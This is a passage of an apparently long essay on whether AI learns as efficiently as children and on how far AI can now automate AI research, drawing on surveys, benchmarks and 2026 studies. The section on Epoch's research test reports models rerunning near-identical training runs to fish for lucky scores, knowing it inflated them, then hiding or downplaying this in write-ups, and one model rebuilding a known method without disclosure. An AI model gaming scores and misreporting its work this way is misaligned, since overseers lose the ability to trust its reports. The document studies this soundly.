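The tests include BLiMP, which presents pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar and checks whether the model assigns the correct one a higher probability. The best entries mostly changed the training exercise. A "masked" model learns by filling in hidden words using the text on both sides, rather than by predicting the next word. The 2025 winner on language tasks in the 10-million-word track was a masked model that adjusted which words it hid as training went on. Other strong entries combined filling in hidden words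 with predicting the next word. Hiding different words on each pass probably helps because it gives the model a new exercise from the same sentence.

Making the text more childlike has helped less. *BabyBabelLM* (2025) cites a study in which training on speech addressed to children did not consistently improve grammar in English, French or German. Choosing the right sentence from a pair is far easier than holding a conversation. In 2023 Frank wrote that models trained on human amounts of text could at best produce incoherent continuations.

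Other researchers have used recordings of what particular children saw and heard. A boy named Sam wore a head camera for 61 hours between the ages of six and 25 months, about 1% of the time he was awake, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Learns Words From a Human Baby’s Perspective, Using Headcam Footage*. Researchers trained a simple model on still frames from the video and transcripts of what people said, about 250,000 words. Science News' *How do babies learn words?* reports that the model could match words such as "ball", "cat" and "car" to pictures more often than not. The model had no built-in knowledge of language, so such knowledge isn't necessary for learning what some common nouns refer to, though this is a small part of what Sam learned in those months.

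The most detailed recordings come from the First 1,000 Days project at Princeton University, which put cameras and microphones in 15 homes for 12 to 14 hours a day. Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues (2026), in *The Richness of Experience*, trained a separate model on the speech around each of eight children, which came to between 6 and 27 million words per child. The models started with random weights and received only sound. One part of each model learned to divide speech into units of 20 milliseconds, and another learned to predict the next unit. Training followed the order of the days and, after each day, repeated samples from earlier days, mostly recent ones.

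The models learned thousands of words, and on average their progress through a standard list of early words was within 22 days of the children's. In two simulated years, one model learned nearly all of the 649 words on the list when it heard all the speech, 80 when it heard 30% of each day's speech, and none when it heard 10%. The model also needed to hear each day's speech 25 to 30 times to keep up with the child, and it struggled to learn words with five or fewer exposures.

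These models seem to speed up as children do, unlike Frank's. But Raviv and colleagues built in some of the acceleration by lengthening the model's waking hours and by delaying word learning until the sounds were stable. They also adjusted the learning rate, the amount of replay and the frequency of updates to fit each child, so the close match is weaker evidence than it looks. A word counted as "learned" if the model could confidently predict its sounds in at least 15 places, even if the model had not learned its meaning. The input was clean synthetic speech made from transcripts, without the noise of a real home.

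Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to vision-language models in *BabyVLM-V2*. They trained a compact model from scratch on video and speech recorded around infants, and adapted the vision tests of the NIH Baby Toolbox, a set of American tests for young children, into ten tasks on spatial reasoning, memory and vocabulary. The model beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on some of them, but GPT-4o came out in 2024, and BabyVision showed that vision was a weak point even for later models. The small model had also trained on scenes much like those in the tests. The result shows that the right data can replace a great deal of other data for a narrow set of skills.

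### What children have besides words

Comparing the number of words that children and AI models learn from may be unfair to the models, because a newborn's brain has already been shaped by hundreds of millions of years of evolution. Some psychologists think infants are born with a basic grasp of objects, people and events. Joshua Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, says in the university's *What children can teach us about building better AI* that today's AI can start "very dumb" and become very smart, whereas "humans are intelligent from the start".

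The size of the human genome limits how much evolution can have passed on to children. The genome has about 3 billion letters, each worth two bits, so it can hold at most about 750 megabytes. GPT-3's training text was roughly 2 terabytes, more than 2,000 times as much. Genes therefore can't contain anything like a training set, though they can contain a compact plan for a brain that learns well. Such a plan would explain how children learn from so little data, but developers would still have to find one as good to make models as efficient.

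Children also take in far more than words. The eyes send the brain roughly on the order of a megabyte of data a second. At one megabyte a second, a child awake for 12 hours a day receives nearly 80 terabytes of visual data by the age of five, about 40 times the size of GPT-3's training text.

Most of those bytes are repetitive, because a room looks much the same from one second to the next. Children born blind also learn to talk, so sight cannot be essential to learning language efficiently. The objection is stronger for physical skills, because a six-year-old has spent years handling things and few recordings exist of robots doing so.

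### Learning after training

A trained model can learn much faster than its training history suggests. If someone defines an invented word in a request, the model can use it correctly in the next sentence. The best systems of November 2026 also worked out the rules of the ARC-AGI-3 games in about as few moves as people. Researchers call this "in-context learning", and it doesn't change the model's weights.

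If a model's initial training corresponds to evolution and early childhood together, it is fairer to compare a schoolchild's learning with how the trained model learns from a few examples. On some tasks, the difference in data efficiency then shrinks or disappears. But Frank notes in both articles that models usually gain this ability only after training on far more data than any child receives.

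What a model learns in a conversation also doesn't last beyond it unless the model can keep notes, whereas the child who learned "ibex" at the zoo still knows the word a month later. Notes work well for facts and instructions, but less well for skills that are hard to put into words, such as a sense of which experiments tend to fail.

Developers could instead keep adjusting the weights while people use the model. But training on new material tends to overwrite what a network learned before. One remedy is the replay used in the Princeton experiment, which mixes old material with the new, but it requires storing the old material and going over it many times. A company would also have to check that a model that changes every day remains safe and reliable.

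Most models learn in batches. The developer collects new data, trains a successor and releases it to everyone. A single copy that spends a year on a project does not become more skilled in the way an apprentice would.

### Where data is scarce

Poor data efficiency is a small problem for developers when examples are plentiful or cheap to make. They pay for the training once and can then run many copies of the model. In programming and mathematics, a computer can generate exercises and check the answers, so a model can practise far more than any person could.

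How much data a model needs matters in fields where more examples are hard to get at any price. A rare disease may have a few hundred recorded cases. Many languages have little written text, and isiXhosa, spoken by millions of people in South Africa, has no public collection of the kind BabyLM uses. Developers may also run out of good new general text, as Frank warned in 2023.

Much of the 2026 work on the problem is still small in scale. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced the latest BabyLM Challenge, which added a track for English, Dutch and Chinese, and China held *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026). *Squeezing More from Limited Data* looks at recursive transformers, networks that pass text through the same layers several times to get more computation out of each weight. A method that wins with 10 million words may make little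 difference with 10 trillion, because a model with that much text has less need to learn as much as possible from each sentence.

AI research has both kinds of data. Small experiments are cheap enough to run by the thousand, so a model can learn from thousands of results. Even the largest companies can afford only a few full-sized training runs, so a researcher judging what will work at that scale has only a handful of examples to learn from.

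## Why programming and AI research were expected to be automated last

In 2023 AI researchers expected AI to need about 27 years to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous math problems with a million-dollar prize each, but it took three years. By then AI was also writing most of the new code at Anthropic and Google. Premise 2 has therefore failed for programming and hard technical reasoning. These successes are much weaker evidence about research judgement, the ability to decide what is worth studying and what a result means.

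### Why research might come last

Research judgement is hard to teach even to people. Nobody has written down rules for choosing a good question, or for telling whether a surprising result is a discovery or a bug. Both seem to require a broad understanding of how things work, as Brooks thought programming did. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a government-backed review of the science, names two practical obstacles. AI researchers have to manage ambiguous goals, and it takes them a long time to learn whether a change to an algorithm improved a model.

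Another argument is that jobs consist of many tasks. Machines can fully replace a worker only when they can do every task, so full automation has to wait for the hardest one. Uncertainty about the individual tasks pushes the forecast date back further. Suppose a job has ten tasks, and machines have a 90% chance of mastering each by 2035. If the chances are independent, the chance that machines master all ten is 0.9^10, or about 35%. A forecaster can therefore be confident about each task and still doubt that the whole job will be automated by then.

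The part of research that is hardest to automate also limits how much partial automation can speed up the whole. Suppose a researcher spends half her time writing code and the other half choosing experiments and interpreting them. If AI makes the coding eight times faster, her output rises by a factor of 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/8), or about 1.8. Choosing and interpreting experiments then take up nearly nine tenths of her time. Even if the coding took no time, her output would only double.

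### Why it might come early

Programming happens entirely on a computer, so a machine can do it without hands. Other programs can check the machine's work, and it can learn from the enormous amounts of code people have published and their long discussions of what was wrong with it. Much of this is true of AI research too. These advantages don't depend on how clever a person has to be to do the work.

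AI companies also choose what to automate, and they have much more reason to start with their own work than with surgery. Their engineers understand the work, can try a new tool the same day, and get better models sooner if the tool helps.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, expects coding to be among the first jobs automated. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which AI takes over coding, then AI research, and only afterwards most other work. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026), which Kokotajlo also worked on, forecasts a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. By its definition, a company has one when it would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than have the world's best human team without any AI. The forecast puts the chance that AI can do all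 white-collar work before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

Part of this order follows from the definitions, because an AI that can do all white-collar work can also do AI research. Lifland and colleagues also claim that research will not delay the automation of the rest, whereas on premise 2 it should be one of the last kinds of work to be automated.

Many employees of leading AI companies take early automation seriously. In July 2026, 1,171 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that these companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". The signatories are not a random sample of their colleagues, and a company can be wrong about its own prospects, but the signatories see the work every day.

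### What researchers expected in 2016

The main evidence that experts expected AI research to be automated last is a series of surveys led by Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. For the first survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) contacted 1,634 people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015, and 352 replied in May and June 2016.

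The respondents expected the job of AI researcher to be automated later than any other job in the survey. The median estimate was 80 years among those who earned their first degree in Europe, 109 years in Asia and 124 years in North America.

The table that contains these figures has a mistake in it. According to the paper's abstract, respondents expected AI to outperform people at driving a truck within 11 years, at retail work within 15 and at surgery within 37. But the row labelled "truck driver" has estimates of 31 to 46 years, and the row labelled "surgeon" has 10 to 20. Everything fits if three of the labels have each slipped to the wrong row:

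| Job | Abstract | Label printed on the matching row | Europe | North America | Asia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 11 years | Retail salesperson | 13.2 | 10.6 | 10.2 |
| Retail salesperson | 15 years | Surgeon | 18.8 | 20.2 | 10.0 |
| Surgeon | 37 years | Truck driver | 46.4 | 41.0 | 31.4 |
| AI researcher | not given | AI researcher | 80.0 | 123.6 | 109.0 |
| All jobs | 120 years | Full automation | 130.8 | 168.6 | 104.2 |

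The three wrong labels are only swapped with each other, so the row for AI researchers is probably correct. With the labels corrected, respondents expected AI researchers' work to be automated between 34 and 83 years after surgeons' work, depending on the region.

The exact numbers are unreliable. Among respondents from Asia, the estimated date for automating AI researchers' work was five years later than the date for automating all jobs, which is impossible because AI research is one of those jobs.

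The same researchers gave much earlier dates for tasks than for jobs. They expected AI to write code for simple algorithms, such as sorting a list, within about 8 years, and to do mathematical research in 43 years. The survey defined mathematical research as routinely coming up with and proving theorems fit for the top journals.

### What researchers expected in 2023

The October 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), was much larger. The researchers wrote to people who had published in six leading conferences and journals, and offered each of them $50. They kept the invitation vague to avoid attracting people with strong views on the subject. Of about 18,500 people with working addresses, 2,778 (15%) replied.

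Each respondent gave three points for each event, such as the years by which they thought it had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's points and averaged the curves. Each reported date is the year in which the average curve reaches 50%. A task counted as feasible once one of the best-funded laboratories could get AI to do it within a year if it chose to.

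Respondents expected most of the 39 tasks to be feasible within ten years. They gave AI at least an even chance of building a payment-processing website from scratch by 2028, and the same for fine-tuning a language model without help. These were among the tasks they thought would take longest:

| Task | Years from 2023 |
|---|---|
| Replicate a high-quality machine learning paper | 12 |
| Install the electrical wiring in a new home | 17 |
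| Research and write a high-quality machine learning paper | 19 |
| Prove theorems fit for the top mathematics journals | 22 |
| Solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | 27 |

Grace and colleagues also asked some respondents to name a job likely to be among the last that machines could fully take over, and sorted the answers into standard occupational categories. "Computer and Mathematical" was the most common, with 91 answers, followed by the life, physical and social sciences with 77 and healthcare practitioners and technicians with 56.

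Only 91 answers named a computing or mathematical job, which is well short of a consensus. That is about 12% of 774, the number of people who estimated when machines could do every job in the same part of the survey. The category includes ordinary programmers and statisticians as well as AI researchers. Respondents had also just estimated when AI could replace AI researchers, which may have made them think of their own job. They seem to have found that question awkward. It was the most skipped of the survey's ordinary questions, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, although 90% of those who saw it answered.

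So the survey supports premise 2 less than the headline result suggests. The respondents expected AI to handle substantial programming tasks within five years, but many still thought computing jobs would be among the last to be automated. The argument about the hardest part of a job makes these views compatible. But someone who holds both cannot also say that programming as such needs intelligence that machines will lack for decades.

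### Why one survey gave both 2047 and 2116

The 2023 respondents gave an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation of labor by 2116. These dates should be close together, because jobs consist of tasks, and machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every job. The argument about the hardest part does not explain the gap, because "every task" already includes the hardest one.

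AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) explains that different people answered the two questions, so the 69-year difference does not mean that individuals contradicted themselves. The difference is also unlikely to be due to chance, because one question received 1,714 answers and the other 774, and the 2016 and 2022 surveys also found differences of more than sixty years.

Grace and colleagues do not know why the answers about tasks and jobs differ, but they suggest several possible reasons. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about all jobs came after questions about particular ones, and thinking about an actual surgeon or truck driver may make automation seem further off. People may also think of physical work when they hear "occupation" but not when they hear "task".

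Some respondents may have estimated when employers would start using the machines. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes the 2116 date as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. That reading contradicts the question, which included the instruction "think feasibility, not adoption".

Other details of the method also affect the forecasts. Respondents who named years for fixed probabilities put high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that fitting and combining the curves also requires several judgement calls.

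For premise 2, this mainly means that the forecasts for AI researchers are probably later than even the respondents believed, because asking about jobs rather than tasks seems to add decades. The forecasts of 80 to 124 years from 2016 are best compared with the 122 years respondents gave for all jobs, not the 45 years they gave for all tasks. The order of the jobs is better evidence than the dates, and AI research does come last of the four.

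AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024. Grace wrote in October 2025 that the results were "coming soon", but AI Impacts had not posted them on its blog by May 2026, and they don't seem to have appeared since. Either way, the answers predate the events that now matter most.

### Two prize problems in three months

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). The agents proved that the equations can "blow up", giving infinite speeds, when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

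On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found the proof with Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). A computer has checked every step of the proof.

The 2023 respondents had expected this around 2050. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that most forecasters of the past 18 months had also expected slower progress than occurred.

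They also seem to have got the order wrong. They expected AI to write a good machine learning paper eight years before it solved a prize problem. If progress had simply been faster than they expected, AI would now be better at writing such papers than at solving famous problems. But in direct tests during 2026, AI agents did much worse at open-ended AI research than these proofs would suggest.

The difference probably arises because proofs are easier to check than machine learning papers. A computer can tell whether a proof is right, so thousands of agents can follow bad ideas with little harm until one finds a good one, but no program can certify that a machine learning paper is worth reading. The respondents ranked the tasks roughly by how hard they are for people, which turned out to be a poor guide to how hard they are for machines.

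### How much of the code AI writes

*80% Code Used In Claude Is Written By Claude, Claims Anthopic* (Ghosh, 2026) reports that by June 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the new production code at Anthropic. In April, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generated 75% of his company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn. Google's engineers still approve that code (EconoTimes, *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*, 2026). The share seems to be lower elsewhere. In a survey by the company Sonar, 1,149 people who write code or manage developers estimated that AI had written or significantly helped with 42% of their code in 2025.

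These percentages measure how much of the code AI wrote, which can overstate how much of the work it did. An engineer who spends a morning deciding what a program should do and then has Claude write all of it has still done much of the programming. Even so, no company could merge this much AI-written code if AI still understood code as poorly as it did in 2017, when Brooks wrote about it.

The argument about the hardest part of a job has held up better. *Anthropic Technical Expert* (Richmond, 2026) reports that Fiona Fung, who manages the Claude Code team at Anthropic, said in June that "coding is no longer the bottleneck". By then, the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as before. If something else is now the bottleneck, research has sped up much less than eightfold, as in the example of the researcher who spends half her time on code.

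In September, Anthropic also said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, according to *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026). Anthropic chose both this measure and the 80% figure for code, and the two measure different things. Still, the gap between them is roughly what one would expect if AI writes most of the code while people set most of the direction.

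### Whether research judgement will come last

Finding a long proof takes a kind of judgement, because at each stage the system has to guess which intermediate result is worth trying. There are too many to try them all, however much computing power it has. The proofs are therefore some evidence that AI can learn to recognise promising ideas, at least where it can quickly find out that it was wrong.

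But people had chosen both problems long before, and had stated exactly what would count as a solution. People may also have helped choose the methods. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026) quotes Alpöge describing how he guided the approach until Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up its method for Navier–Stokes after hearing about his unpublished work with Alpöge, but OpenAI denies having seen that work. Neither result would count as full mathematical research by the standard of the 2016 survey, which required AI to come up with the theorems as well as prove them.

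AI research is a harder test because its feedback is often slow and expensive. A company can do only a few full-sized training runs, so it cannot have 10,000 agents try mostly wrong ideas and keep the one that works. Lifland and colleagues estimated how good AI's research judgement is by keeping only the runs of their forecasting model that matched the recent acceleration at Anthropic. In those runs, AI had typically reached the level of a median researcher by September 2026. However, they inferred this from the speed of progress and did not test the judgement of either AI or human researchers.

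Research judgement may still be among the last abilities AI acquires. That would delay when a company could do without human researchers, but AI could still speed up the research that people direct.

If AI lacks research judgement, that would also do little to support the argument for calm, which depends on a link between research and what children can do. Young children don't have research judgement. Most people never acquire it, and those who do acquire it as adults, over years of watching experiments fail. AI would probably lack it because examples are few and feedback is slow, and an AI that could tie shoelaces or follow a family conversation would face the same difficulty.

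## How much AI research AI can now do

By late 2026, AI systems could write most of the code for AI research and run long series of experiments on their own. But the new methods and complete studies they produced fell short of good human work. People who use these systems get more research done, though estimates of the increase range from about 2 to 12 times.

A research project can be simplified to five main steps: choosing a question, forming an idea, writing the code, running the experiments and judging the results. The research group Epoch AI divides the work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks, and rates from 0 to 5 how far current AI automates each one.

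### Writing code and running experiments

Coding is the part of AI research that AI has automated most. The AI researchers Owen (2024) interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* already thought engineering would be easier to automate than coming up with ideas. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reports in his newsletter, Import AI (2026), that most people he meets at the leading companies now code entirely through AI, and increasingly also have it write the tests and check the code.

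Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% on SWE-bench, a test in which models fix bugs in real software. Such scores overstate how useful the code is. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in its *Notes* in March 2026 that the software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the automatic tests.

Running experiments used to be much harder for AI. *EXP-Bench* (2025) tested agents on 461 tasks from 51 leading AI papers. They scored 20% to 35% on single aspects such as the design or the code, but completed only 0.5% of the experiments. The chances multiply, so if an experiment has four parts and an agent gets each right 27% of the time, it gets all four right about once in 200 attempts.

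Early in 2026, *ResearchGym* found that AI agents were impatient, managed time and computing power badly, and were too confident in weak ideas. But in one run, an agent beat the method from a paper that a leading conference had singled out in 2025. By July, agents could do all the engineering for two research projects, though the projects failed for other reasons.

People working with AI have also become faster as the models have improved. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a training program run faster. Those with Claude Fable 5 got as far in about 4.4 hours as those with the older Claude Opus 4.6 did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This compares two AI models, so the gain over working without AI could be much larger. But the participants had a fixed goal and could measure their progress by timing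 the program, which is often not true of research.

### Finding a new training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), published by Epoch AI in October 2026, reports a test of the whole research process, from idea to result. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had to invent a technique for the second stage of training, which uses rewards. Each model had 3,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is an hour's use of one AI chip) and no internet access. The technique had to beat a strong existing method, and Epoch compared the gain with that of a recent human invention that neither model had seen.

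*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, published in January 2026, describes the method that humans invented. The usual methods for training a model to program give each attempt a single score. A long program may fail because of one line, and the score does not show which. The new method also uses error messages and other comments. The model reconsiders its attempt using this feedback, and training moves it towards what it would have written if it had known the feedback beforehand.

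By a generous measure, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but its technique made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar training times and counted only the part of the technique that was within the rules, the figure fell to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. According to the full report (Owen 2026), Fable 5 achieved 2%, which is effectively nothing.

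Both models overstated what they had done. When they got stuck, they repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from the lucky ones. If scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the mean on average, even if the method has no effect. Both models recognized in their working notes that the reruns would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its own as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (copies of a model saved during training). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also made the techniques sound newer than they were. A person would therefore have to check all the work, which takes up some of the time the AI saves.

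Two newer models had probably read about the human method during training. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding it, without saying so. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to build it and gave up after several disappointing experiments. Neither fully matched the original, nor did Fable 5 when Epoch gave it the text of the paper. These models had trouble carrying out ideas, not only coming up with them, so AI's engineering ability is less complete than the coding scores suggest.

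An important limitation of the test is that it compares the models with a single, successful human paper. Most research ideas fail, and many human teams with 3,000 GPU-hours would probably have fallen short of its results too. A score of 15% is therefore weak evidence that the models are worse than a typical researcher. The misleading write-ups are stronger evidence of a weakness, because an honest researcher who found nothing would have said so.

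### Answering an open question

Most tests of AI research give the AI a score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on research that has no such score. They gave the agents the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were not yet published, so the agents could not look up the answers. The papers' own authors graded the work. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation and prefer it to sending AI-written papers to anonymous reviewers, who are overworked and often disagree.

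The agents did all the engineering, but the authors rejected both results. Two cases are a very small sample, and authors may be hard on an answer that differs from their own. But hardly anyone knows the questions better, and a polished write-up is less likely to mislead them than to mislead a hurried reviewer.

More recent models also fall short on ordinary research work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

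People supplied the question in both the Epoch test and the shadow evaluations, so the results provide very little evidence about whether AI can choose one. Clark is confident that AI will keep improving at engineering, but he admits in a reply to an Import AI reader that there is little evidence of AI insights big enough to change a field.

All these tests go out of date quickly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

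### How the human steps limit the speed-up

AI can speed up research a good deal without doing all of it. If AI makes a share p of the work s times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

Suppose a project used to take 100 days, and AI does 80 days' worth of the work ten times faster. Those 80 days shrink to 8 and the other 20 stay the same, so the project takes 28 days, which is 3.6 times faster. If AI does 95 days' worth of the work instead, also ten times faster, the project takes 14.5 days, which is 6.9 times faster.

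| Share of work sped up (p) | Speed-up of that share (s) | Overall speed-up | Time then spent on the remaining steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10 | 3.6 | 71% |
| 80% | 100 | 4.8 | 96% |
| 95% | 10 | 6.9 | 34% |
| 95% | 100 | 16.8 | 84% |

If AI speeds up 80% of the work, making it another ten times faster raises the overall speedup only from 3.6 to 4.8 times, and even an infinitely fast AI couldn't raise it past 5. Using AI for some of the remaining steps helps much more. For a company in this position, an AI that could reliably judge results would be more useful than one that writes code faster.

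The formula can also be used in reverse, starting from the overall gain. Anthropic's staff informally report that AI makes them about 12 times as productive. If that is right, the steps that AI does not speed up made up at most a twelfth of the original work, about 8%. Either AI is also helping people choose questions and interpret results, even if it does these things badly alone, or the staff are overestimating the gain. Thomas Kwa of METR gave a much lower estimate in July, arguing that Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code implies that coding agents alone make its researchers somewhat more than twice as productive.

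### How much faster Anthropic is progressing

A METR team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research between August and October 2026. It looked at internal test results, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the findings. On well-defined tasks, Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. METR tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other factors had mattered more in late 2025.

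METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports an acceleration of 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the tests. Including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4 times. The report also discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

Doubling the pace of AI progress takes much more than doubling researchers' output, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. A model's ability depends on how much computing power goes into training it and how well the training methods use that power. If each used to supply half of the progress and computing power grows no faster than before, better methods have to supply three times as much progress as they did to double the overall pace. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

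Finding better methods takes both people's work and chips for experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter equally, so progress on methods grows with the square root of the work. To make that progress two to three times faster with the same chips, researchers would have to do four to nine times as much work. The easy improvements also run out sooner at the faster pace, which brings her estimate to roughly ten times today's work. She calls this very uncertain, but it is close to what the staff reported.

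The blogger nostalgebraist suggests a simpler cause in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, which is that Anthropic may just have been later than OpenAI in benefiting from large-scale training by reward. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models that reason at length before answering, and nobody attributed that change to coding agents. Progress in Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor in late 2025.

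This explanation fits the start of Anthropic's acceleration well, and METR also thinks AI played a smaller part then. The disagreement is about why the faster pace has lasted. Anthropic's redactions include METR's reasons for crediting AI, so outsiders can't evaluate them.

### What pretraining loss measures

OpenAI has published evidence of a different kind. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, gives the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the first stage of training, and the loss is the model's average error in predicting text it has not seen. For a text of N tokens,

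L = −(1/N) · Σ log P(token | the tokens before it).

A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero, and one that always gave it a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, using natural logarithms. OpenAI tested its models on some of its own code that it had kept out of their training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, which correspond to typical probabilities of 37% and 40% for the correct token. The first model to produce groundbreaking mathematics had a loss of about 0.76, or a typical probability of 47%.

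In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's pretraining loss over time, leaving out an internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, 7.1 times as fast. The usual scaling law predicts a slowdown instead.

Loss measures only part of a model's capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that GPT-4o and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had about the same loss, but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. Much of the difference came from training by reward. A sevenfold change in the loss trend therefore does not mean that AI overall is improving seven times as fast.

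### Why OpenAI's loss fell faster

AI assistance probably explains little of the sudden change in February 2026. A large training run takes several months, so most of the research behind a model released around March must date from 2025 or earlier, when agents were much weaker.

In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) explains OpenAI's progress without assuming that AI helped. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described its model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this view, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied everything its researchers had learned, and then, with a method that worked, used computing power that was already available.

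The data fit this account. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model, which scored about the same as the much later GPT-5.5. Part of the 2026 drop in loss therefore only brought OpenAI back to the level it had already reached with GPT-4.5.

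The figure of seven may also be too high. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the published figures make earlier progress look slower than it was if they do not correct for the change. The test set is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but does not rule it out.

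Cotra's square-root rule gives a rough idea of how much AI could have contributed. If researchers did 12 times as much work with the same chips, they would find better methods about 3.5 times as fast. A sevenfold acceleration would take about 50 times as much work. OpenAI was also using more computing power to train its models, which could explain part of the acceleration, but the calculation still suggests that AI assistance is unlikely to have caused most of it.

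AI's share may well have grown during the year. Agents could plausibly help with much of pretraining research. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using combinations of the public training methods and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. Collecting and filtering text involves a lot of code, and researchers can test a filter in a small training run. Pachocki writes that an "avalanche of fundamental pretraining advancements", like the one in mathematics, could conceivably come as soon as 2027, which suggests that he does not think AI has already caused one.

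### Whether children are good at the missing steps

Premise 2 would be better supported if AI failed at research because it lacked an ability that children have. The most plausible candidates are exploring, learning from a few trials and noticing surprises.

Some of the failures look like poor exploration. Sol and Fable 5 repeated nearly the same experiment when they should have tried something else, whereas Gopnik's four-year-olds readily consider unusual explanations. Sol was also bad at the ARC-AGI-3 games. But GPT-6 Astra played them almost perfectly when it could keep its reasoning between moves. It still failed to match a training method that it partly remembered, so exploring well in a small game is evidently not enough for research.

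AI is also catching up at learning from a few trials. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Claude Fable 5.2 and two versions of Gemini 4 were the first models to improve substantially over ten plays of a board game. Epoch AI deliberately chose an obscure game, and argues that working it out from scratch resembles working out something new in science. If this was the missing ability, these models should do clearly better than Sol on a human invention they have not seen. Epoch plans to repeat its test, which may soon show whether they do.

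Children notice when a toy does something unexpected. The models in Epoch's test showed similar awareness, recognising that their improvements came from luck, but they still reported the improvements as progress. Owen and Bye think this was probably reward hacking, in which a model pursues a high score in ways its developers did not intend, though they don't rule out confusion. Training that rewards scores could produce this behaviour even in a system with all of a child's abilities.

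AI's remaining weakness is judging whether a result is real, new and important. A six-year-old can't do this either, because it requires telling a lucky training run from a better method and knowing what other researchers have already tried. People learn this by studying statistics, reading and having their own work criticised. Developers could train models on the same kind of criticism, but good examples are expensive because an expert may need days to find what is wrong with a single study.

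## Which dangers need child-like abilities and which do not

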